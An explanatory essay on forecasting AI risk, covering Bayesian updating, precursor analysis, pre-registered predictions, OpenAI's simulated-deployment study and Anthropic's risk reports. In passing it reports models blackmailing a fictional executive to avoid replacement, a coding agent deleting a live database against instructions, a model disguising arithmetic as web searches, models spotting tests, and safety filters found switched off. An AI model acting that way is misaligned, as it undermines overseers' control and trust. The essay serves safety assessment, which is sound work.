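Suppose assessors expect a type of system to have one serious failure per 100 system-years, but aren't very sure. They might choose a gamma prior with a shape of 0.5 and 50 system-years, which gives an average of 0.5/50, or 0.01 failures per system-year. They then see two failures in 100 system-years. The new average is 2.5/150, or about 0.017, which is between the original 0.01 and the 0.02 in the new data. The 95% range is still wide, from 0.003 to 0.043.

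The result depends on how much weight the assessors gave their first estimate. If they had chosen a shape of 5 and 500 system-years, the initial average would also have been 0.01, but the same two failures would have raised it only to 0.012. They should therefore write down the prior before any failures happen and report how a weaker or stronger prior would change the result.

The Reactor Safety Study's figure is another example. With a shape of 0.5 and 10,000 reactor-years, the initial average is one in 20,000. One core melt in 500 reactor-years changes this to 1.5/10,500, or one in 7,000. A reasonable observer in April 1979 could have almost tripled the estimate because of one accident.

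Pasman and Rogers, in *Can we verify and intrinsically validate risk assessment results?*, describe a way to include precursors as well. Analysts draw an event tree, count how often events across an industry stopped at each branch, and use the counts to update each branch's probability. Suppose gangs broke into 40 hospital suppliers, reached the update system in ten of these cases and sent out a harmful update in one. The counts suggest probabilities of about 25% for reaching the update system and 10% for then sending out a harmful update. Forty break-ins can't show how often a harmful update would close every hospital in a country, so the probability of that last step still depends on judgement. Pasman and Rogers note that analysts have known how to combine such data since 1981 but are still reluctant to do so.

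### Learning from a record with no events

A gamma prior specifies a probability for every possible rate, but most assessors' beliefs are not that detailed. Littlewood and several colleagues developed *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which the assessor states only one or two beliefs and the analyst finds the most pessimistic prior consistent with them.

Suppose the hospital assessors have studied how hospital networks connect and are 90% sure that at most one attack in 10,000 would spread from one hospital to another. They want to show that the true figure is below one in 1,000. The most pessimistic prior puts the 90% at exactly one in 10,000, since any lower rate would make an event-free record more likely. It puts the other 10% just above one in 1,000, the unacceptable rate that would be easiest to mistake for a safe one. After n attacks with no spread, the confidence that the rate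 is below one in 1,000 is at least

0.9e^(−n/10,000) / (0.9e^(−n/10,000) + 0.1e^(−n/1,000))

A year with 300 attacks and no spread raises the confidence from 90% to 92%, and 830 attacks with no spread raise it to 95%. The rule of three, which uses no prior belief, would require 3,000 attacks with no spread to reach 95%.

The assessors need fewer attacks only because they start out 90% sure. If they started out 50% sure, they would need about 3,270. So they have to justify their initial belief with evidence, such as tests of whether an intruder in one hospital's network can reach another's. As with any event-free record, the result holds only while attackers use the same AI models.

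### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia and killed 189 people, after faulty sensor data caused its software to push the nose down repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines to remind pilots how to respond. In early December, FAA analysts estimated that without a software fix, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The estimate assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would react correctly. The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

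A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after most other countries had done so. A committee of the House of Representatives made the estimate public that December.

The decision looks less strange when the estimate is applied to the months before the fix. Fifteen crashes among about 4,800 aircraft, each flying for 30 years, is about one crash per 10,000 aircraft-years. Only about 300 MAX aircraft were flying that winter, so the chance of another crash before mid-March was roughly 1%. The FAA may have considered this risk acceptable for a short time, though passengers might not have.

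The estimate was probably far too low. When the first aircraft crashed, the fleet had flown very roughly 150 aircraft-years, so the observed rate was more than 60 times the predicted one. A rate calculated from one crash is too high on average, because regulators tend to look hardest at aircraft that have just crashed. The warning to pilots should also have reduced the risk. But the FAA's figure relied on a very large reduction, and the assumption that 99 crews out of 100 would cope had little support. The gamma formula would have shown how much of the claimed safety came from that assumption, though it wouldn't have given the right answer.

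AI developers could face a similar choice after a first serious incident. They might calculate that harm is unlikely during the few weeks needed to repair a safeguard, and leave the model available. Before relying on that calculation, they should check whether its assumptions would have made the incident itself very unlikely.

### What counts as a precursor for AI

An AI event counts as a precursor only in relation to a scenario the assessors have written down. They mark which steps happened and estimate the chance that the remaining ones would have followed.

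Suppose the gang in the opening example reached the supplier's update system. The assessors estimate a 20% chance that it would have sent out a harmful update unnoticed, a 25% chance that the update would then have disabled most hospitals, and a 10% chance that the backups would also have failed. If each estimate is conditional on the steps before it, the chance that such an intrusion leads to a national shutdown is their product, 0.5%. If the yearly risk of a shutdown is one in a thousand, and such intrusions are the only route to one, they should happen about once every five years (0.001 ÷ 0.005 = 0.2 a year). The chance of three intrusions in one year would then be only about 0.1%. If three did occur, the assessors would have to raise the overall estimate or explain why they now think the later steps are less likely.

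Several real events would qualify as precursors. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to break into at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, and threatened to publish the stolen data. For an extortion scenario this was an actual incident rather than a near miss, because the victims were harmed. For the hospital ransomware scenario it was a precursor, because the criminal completed the break-in but didn't encrypt the records. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it identified as Chinese state-sponsored had used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, and that a few of the attacks succeeded. That is a precursor for scenarios in which AI lets a small team attack many targets at once.

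Precursors to accidents can occur without an attacker. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database after the customer had told it not to change anything, though the customer recovered the data. An OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian health department's website in June 2026 belongs on the list of precursors for scenarios in which an agent exceeds its permissions. To estimate how close the breach came to serious harm, assessors would have to know what else the agent could have reached from the website.

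Some of the best precursors for the hospital shutdown didn't involve AI. In February 2024, criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical payments, and disrupted hospitals and pharmacies across the United States for weeks. That July, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, some of them in hospitals. Both provide evidence about how far disruption spreads from a shared supplier, whether or not a future attacker uses AI.

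Misbehaviour in a laboratory test differs from a near miss because no step of a real accident takes place. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, for example, language models threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair to avoid being replaced. The experiment does not show how often such situations arise, but it could help assessors estimate what a model would do in one, if the test was realistic enough.

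Precursor analysis will be harder for AI than for reactors. The NRC has failure records for pumps and generators, while assessors of AI have to guess how likely most of the remaining steps to an accident were. Few developers have to report near misses, so those on record are partly the ones that companies chose to publish. Attackers, unlike storms, also learn. A gang that fails once may return with a better plan, so the chance that safeguards fail on a single attempt can greatly understate the danger.

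### Proof of danger or of working safeguards?

The NRC and the campaign group Beyond Nuclear drew opposite lessons from the storm at Duane Arnold. In a presentation on the event, the NRC emphasised that portable equipment had a significant safety benefit. Beyond Nuclear used the same analysis in *Fukushima 10 years later* to argue that a meltdown could still happen in the United States. In the NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho*, staff described the risk as comparatively high although the emergency systems had kept working and inspectors had found no violations.

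A near miss is evidence about both how often the danger arises and how often the safeguard stops it. Suppose the hospital assessors expect a gang to reach the update system once in ten years and think that engineers would miss it 10% of the time. The yearly chance of a gang getting through is then 1%. The estimate of how often a gang reaches the system rests on the equivalent of only five years' experience, and the estimate of how often engineers miss it rests on the equivalent of only five attempts. The next year, a gang reaches the system and the engineers catch it.

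The gamma formula raises the expected number of intrusions per year from 0.5/5 (0.1) to 1.5/6 (0.25). A similar calculation lowers the engineers' chance of missing an intruder from 0.5/5 (10%) to 0.5/6 (8.3%). The yearly chance of a gang getting through roughly doubles, from 1% to about 2.1%, even though the safeguard worked.

When the danger is already familiar, near misses can instead lower the estimated risk. If the assessors had seen 50 intrusions in five years, they would expect ten in the next year. Suppose ten occur and the engineers catch all of them. The expected number of intrusions stays at ten a year, but the estimated chance of missing one falls from 10% to 0.5/15, or 3.3%. The expected number of successful intrusions therefore falls from one a year to one every three years.

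A near miss should therefore cause more alarm when nobody expected the danger to arise so often, and more reassurance when the danger was well known and the doubt was about the safeguard. The shuttle's eroded seals were clearly alarming, since the designers had expected no erosion. Assessors also need to know what stopped the harm. If the engineer noticed the strange login only because of a forgotten password and a chance look at the access log, the hospitals were lucky, and assessors shouldn't count the near miss as a success for the safeguard.

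## Recording predictions before release and checking them afterwards

A *frozen prediction* is one that assessors commit to, along with its scoring rule, before anyone sees the outcome. The hospital assessors can make one because the developer hasn't released the model yet, so nobody knows how many attacks will follow.

A prediction registered before release is stronger evidence than a backtest, because assessors can't fit it to the result, even by accident. If they never publish a score for it, readers can see that the score is missing.

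### How to freeze a prediction

The assessors first define the event, in this example a gang encrypting patient records at a hospital in their country. They then choose the measure, such as the number of these attacks in the merged records of police and insurers, and set the coding rules and any correction for unreported attacks. The period might be the 12 months after release, plus six months for late reports. They also write down what would cancel the forecast. They might decide that only withdrawing the model does, because if every change to its safeguards cancelled the forecast, they would almost never be able to score it.

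Next, the assessors name a rival forecast. The obvious one is that the model will change nothing, so there will be 10 successful attacks, as before. The assessors predict 24. As in a backtest, each forecast's score depends on the probability it gave to the count that occurs. The assessors can work out in advance which forecast each count would favour. If attacks are independent, 17 or more favours theirs, 15 or fewer favours the rival, and 16 is almost a tie. They should also register the parts of their forecast (300 attempts, an 8% success rate, $4 million per attack), so that they can tell if two errors cancel out.

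The assessors then deposit the forecast in a public registry that records the date. If the details would help attackers, they can publish only a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the document. Anyone who later receives the document can recalculate the code to confirm that nobody has altered the text. If the assessors improve their method, they add a dated amendment and keep the original, so that readers can score both. When the forecast period ends, they publish the result, whatever it is.

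Selection bias remains even when predictions are recorded before release and checked afterwards. A developer may hold back a model because its forecast looks alarming, and then nobody learns whether the forecast was right. The tested forecasts are therefore the reassuring ones, including some that were reassuring only because they were too low. As a group, they will tend to underestimate harm even if the forecasting method is unbiased.

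### OpenAI's simulated deployment

OpenAI has tried this on ChatGPT. Ordinary safety tests use prompts that evaluators choose for their difficulty, so they give little idea of how often real users will see a bad reply. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses real conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed. The researchers cut each conversation off after a user message and had the unreleased model write the next reply. They then had a language model grade the replies for misbehaviour. After the release, they graded replies to real users in the same way and compared the rates of misbehaviour.

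The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment, extremism, help with self-harm and encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts, lying about the results of a tool or claiming to have finished a task. The data came from about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The researchers froze only the GPT-5.4 forecasts in advance and reconstructed the forecasts for earlier models afterwards.

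The researchers registered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4. Two of them compared the researchers' predictions with those from another method. The first was "no change", the assumption that each misbehaviour would be as common as it had been with GPT-5.2. The second was OpenAI's existing Challenging Prompts test, which uses real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. This test covers only nine of the content categories, and the researchers converted its results into predicted rates using data from three earlier models.

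| Hypothesis | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The simulation predicts rates better than "no change" | Better in 11 of 20 categories, but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66) | Not supported |
| The simulation predicts rates better than Challenging Prompts | Better in 6 of 9 categories and on average (p = 0.047) | Favourable, but not a confirmation |
| No new type of misbehaviour appears in 0.003% of replies or more | An automated audit found none | Supported, if the audit is sensitive enough |

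Because of the order of events, the second result isn't a confirmation. The researchers registered their first forecasts in March 2026, before GPT-5.4 was released. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the model was in use but before any of them had looked at the outcomes. After looking, they found and corrected two errors in the figures for the rivals. The March forecasts, the only ones made entirely before release, did not significantly beat either rival.

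One of the errors shows why it helps to keep every version. Someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts as 74 per 100,000 replies, when it was 267.7. GPT-5.4's rate was 322.3, so the mistake made "no change" look like a terrible forecast. Correcting it turned the simulation's small average lead into a small deficit.

The scoring rule gave that one category great influence. For a predicted rate p and an observed rate q, the loss per reply is

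−[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

and a lower loss is better. The rule gives most weight to common misbehaviour. The simulation's forecast for invented facts was 2.5 times too low, and its forecast for extremist content was 3.5 times too low. The first error cost about 40 times as much as the second, because GPT-5.4 invented facts about 70 times as often as it produced extremist content. Leaving out invented facts would have put the simulation ahead of "no change" on average. A developer who cares most about the rarer and nastier categories might reasonably choose a rule that penalises the size of the ratio, but has to choose it before seeing the results.

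Predicting "no change" was also hard to beat because many rates had hardly moved. The simulation came closer than "no change" in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less.

The simulation did better at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. For changes of at least that size, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), against seven (54%) for Challenging Prompts. These percentages are uncertain because there were so few cases, and nine of the 13 were reconstructed forecasts for earlier models. The difference comes from five cases. In three of them, all about extremist content, Challenging Prompts had found no bad replies from either model and so predicted no direction. Across all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts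 in 16.

The third hypothesis depends on the audit. Williams and colleagues assumed that it would catch any new type of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 replies. A type that occurred in 0.003% of replies would appear about 20 times on average, so it would be unlikely to appear fewer than ten times. It is much less certain that the audit would catch every type that appears at least ten times. The main evidence is one case, a habit called calculator hacking, which the audit would have found before GPT-5.1's release.

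### The 21-fold miss

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browsing tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The simulation also predicted a large fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11, when in fact the rate tripled.

To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own real conversations. The model and the conversations were the same, so a perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, and any gap had to come from differences between the simulation and the live product. They then compared these results with GPT-5.4's replies to conversations from GPT-5.2's time to see how much using older conversations affected the rates.

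Most of the largest errors, including this one, came from the simulation. With a perfect copy of the live product, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated replies with different software from the live product's. They have since fixed this, and the next frozen forecast will test that explanation.

Tools will remain difficult, because the results of editing files or contacting a website depend on the state of the outside world. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm being forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools, with access to the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of earlier tool results. Another model then tried to tell real sequences of actions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated sequence for the real one 49.5%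 of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked the conversation, code and records, the figure was 11.6%.

A realistic simulation also makes it harder for the model to detect that it is being tested, which matters because a model that detects a test may behave better than usual. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations, it classified at least 98.9% of those from ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real ones. Simulated conversations were close to real ones on this measure and two others.

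The forecasts exclude OpenAI's business customers, developers who use its models through the API, and conversations with attached files. The data would therefore not include attacks that a gang automates through the API.

### How earthquake forecasters test one another

OpenAI's researchers made the forecasts, ran the graders and held the data. Seismologists have separated these jobs.

A forecast is more useful when it is specific enough to be proved wrong. In 1985 the US Geological Survey predicted, with about 95% confidence, that an earthquake of around magnitude 6 would strike Parkfield, California, before 1993. The earthquake came in 2004. Because the agency had recorded the place, size and deadline, nobody could later describe the forecast as a success.

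From 2006 to 2010, several teams competed to forecast earthquakes in California. They divided the state and its surroundings into 7,682 cells, each roughly ten kilometres across, and stated how many earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more they expected in each. There were 31. The most successful forecast was based on the simple idea that larger earthquakes tend to happen where small ones have been frequent. But 17 of the 31 were a large earthquake in northern Mexico and others linked to it, so the teams had fewer than 31 independent results.

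An international project, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, has run testing centres in California, Switzerland, New Zealand and Japan. Modellers submit a forecast, or a program that produces one, and can't change it afterwards. The centre compares the forecast with an earthquake catalogue agreed in advance, and separately scores how well it predicted the number, locations and sizes of earthquakes.

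Separate scores for the number and location of earthquakes were useful. Several of the California forecasts that had matched the number of earthquakes from 2006 to 2010 predicted too many for 2011 to 2015, although they still had the locations about right. A single overall score could have hidden this error, and so could ending the test in 2010. The model based on small earthquakes also outperformed two official US models in the second period.

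A testing centre for AI could hold the developers' forecasts and the graders, then publish scores for every model. It would need an independent record of what happened, which seismologists get from public instruments. Conversations with chatbots are private, so the centre would have to work inside each company or rely on the company's counts.

Outsiders can already do a weaker version of this. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data. They correctly ranked which of two models behaved better 64% of the time, which is better than chance but not accurate enough to base a release on.

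### Extrapolating to rare behaviour

A model might refuse all of a developer's thousand simulated requests for help with a dangerous chemical and still give a harmful answer when users make a hundred thousand such requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from the smaller set of simulated requests.

A language model can answer the same request differently each time. The chance that a request produces a harmful answer is its *elicitation probability*. A request that the model refused in the test may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000. Evaluators can estimate this probability by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular one. They can then identify the most dangerous requests before any of them has produced a harmful answer.

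The method uses only the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. Write Q(n) for the level that one request in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n,

−ln Q(n) = C n^(−k)

where the constants C and k come from fitting those ten values. In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of requests shrinks the logarithm of the probability by the same proportion.

Suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If this pattern continues, it will be 2.67 for one request in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 requests should therefore elicit a harmful answer about 1.7% of the time, even though the evaluators probably saw no harmful answers when they tested 1,000 requests.

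Small errors grow in the extrapolation. If the second figure had been 10⁻⁴·⁵, about three times lower, the forecast for 100,000 requests would have been 0.3%, nearly six times lower. Because the fit uses only ten values, one or two unusual requests can make that much difference.

Jones and colleagues measured the errors using 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and had a language model write 100,000 requests about each. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with the results from sets of 10,000 to 90,000. For the most dangerous request in a set, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the requests had an average error equivalent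 to a factor of about 250. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind, and the simpler method's were too low 72% of the time, against 34% for the new method.

The researchers also forecast the chance of getting the harmful answer at least once when each request in a set is tried once. This chance can be high even if each request is unlikely to succeed. If 100,000 requests each have a one in 100,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. The average error of these forecasts was equivalent to a factor of about 20.

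In most of these tests, the harmful answer was one specific sentence. The probability of a specific sentence is easy to calculate, but dangerous instructions can be worded in other ways. In a smaller test that accepted any answer containing a key term, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

The method assumes that the requests in the test resemble those in use. Jones and colleagues drew both from the same collection, so they tested the effect of more requests but not of different ones. A gang that notices which requests nearly work will write more like them, and the curve fitted to the old requests won't apply. The researchers also tested the method only up to about a thousandfold increase in the number of requests. Popular models handle billions of requests a day, so a forecast from a thousand requests would have to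 extend about a thousand times further than any they checked.

### Frequent misbehaviour and rare catastrophe

If OpenAI's next simulation predicted all 20 rates perfectly, the hospital assessors would have good reason to trust its predictions about invented facts, but hardly any more reason than before to trust an estimate of the chance of a national hospital shutdown.

Part of the problem is sample size. Williams and colleagues point out that a million simulated conversations would probably not include a failure that happens once in ten million. Two analysts might agree about all 20 common misbehaviours but disagree about the catastrophic failure, which one thinks occurs once in ten million conversations and the other once in a billion. The first analyst would give a 90.5% chance of seeing no catastrophic failures in a million conversations, and the second would give 99.9%. Seeing none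 therefore favours the second analyst by a factor of only 1.1, although their estimated rates differ by a factor of 100.

Developers can reduce this problem by sampling risky conversations more heavily. If they include requests about hospital networks 100 times as often as they really occur, they can divide the number of failures on those requests by 100 to estimate the true rate. This works only for risky conversations that someone has already had. Users will ask a model with new abilities for things that no earlier user requested, and the most serious failures could come from those requests.

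A harmful reply is also only the first part of a catastrophe. For a shutdown to happen, someone has to want to cause it, act on the reply, get past the supplier's engineers and spread the damage faster than hospitals can respond. Grading the replies doesn't measure any of these steps. If their combined chance is uncertain by a factor of 100, the estimated chance of a catastrophe is uncertain by about as much, even if the forecast of harmful replies is accurate to within 10%.

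AI researchers have no rule for estimating, say, the frequency of attacks on hospitals from the frequency of lies about a web search. Seismologists do have such a rule for earthquakes, which become about ten times rarer with each one-point increase in magnitude. California had 31 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more in five years, so seismologists would expect about three above 5.95 and 0.3 above 6.95 in the same period. Even so, Japan's official assessors did not anticipate the magnitude 9 earthquake of 2011, because they assumed that the fault off the north-eastern coast would break in smaller sections. Years of correct forecasts for moderate earthquakes would not have shown that this assumption was wrong.

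### Listing what the assessment relies on

When nobody can count outcomes, assessors can still record the assumptions behind an estimate before release and check them afterwards. This is called *assumption tracking*. For each assumption, they write down what evidence would show it to be false, who looks for that evidence, how often, and what happens to the estimate if it appears.

| The hospital assessment relies on | Sign that this is false | Effect on the estimate |
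|---|---|---|
| The safeguards stop three quarters of gangs | Requests reach the model without any record from the filter | Damage could rise from $54 million to $96 million a year |
| The model helps gangs only with the break-in | Investigators find that a gang used it to spread through a network | Success rates for later steps rise |
| Supplier attacks stay within a few hospitals | One faulty update disables hospitals in several regions | The assessors redo the estimate for a national shutdown |

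Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has much of this structure. Its argument about misaligned models consists of eight numbered claims, and a limitations section lists ways they could be wrong. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to pursue a hidden plan without leaving traces. Mowshowitz notes that, according to the report, many of the other claims would fail if this one were false. It should therefore be first on any list of assumptions to watch, and the sign that it is false must be something a model with covert capabilities couldn't hide.

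The report also describes an assumption that failed without anyone noticing. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), from May 2025 until April 2026 these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had access and held about 133 million exchanges with the models. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off the blocking and the record of what the filters would have blocked.

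Anthropic had published its previous risk report in February 2026, in the middle of this period. That report did not include the contractor platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic could have checked every assumption stated in the report without finding the gap, because the report did not state the assumption that the filters covered all outside users.

Counting the flags could have revealed the gap early. The platforms handled roughly 400,000 exchanges a day. If the filters normally flagged one exchange in 100,000, correctly or not, there should have been about four flags a day. With working filters, the chance of a week without any would be less than one in a trillion, so such a week would almost certainly mean that the filters were off. Each platform needs a separate count, because flags from ordinary users would otherwise hide a platform's lack of flags.

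The blog post *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) recommends regularly sending known violations through a filter to see whether it catches them. It also recommends keeping the record separate from the blocking, so that no single setting can disable both. Similar checks might have caught another failure described in the report, in which misconfigured filters let unwanted transcripts into the training data of several generations of models.

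After finding the gap, Anthropic had a language model search everything people had written on the platforms during those months. The Next Web reports that the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own staff and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Employees read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is decent evidence that the gap did little harm, provided the search caught the worst conversations.

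Anthropic still raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* identifies the category as non-novel chemical and biological weapons. The company thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, but concluded that other, similar problems unknown to it were now more likely. This was a sensible response to a failed assumption, because the gap was evidence about how reliably Anthropic detects its own mistakes, and every rating that depends on its safeguards also depends on that reliability.

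The other change, from "very low" to "low" for misaligned models, had a different cause. Anthropic attributed it to recent incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests, but wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low". According to the review that a Claude model wrote for the report, senior people at the company disagreed about the change. There would have been less room for disagreement if Anthropic had stated in February which kinds of incident would raise the rating, and how many.

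Such rules help only if they stay the same. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" the people who might build them. In the August report, it applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic accepts that its models may give such people significant uplift, but judges that they don't meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better, but readers could fairly ask whether the models had crossed the old threshold. A similar question arose about automated research, where METR found it plausible that the models had crossed the early-warning threshold. A developer that changes a threshold can test the same models against both the old and new wording and publish both results, as a forecaster who amends a prediction keeps the original and scores both.
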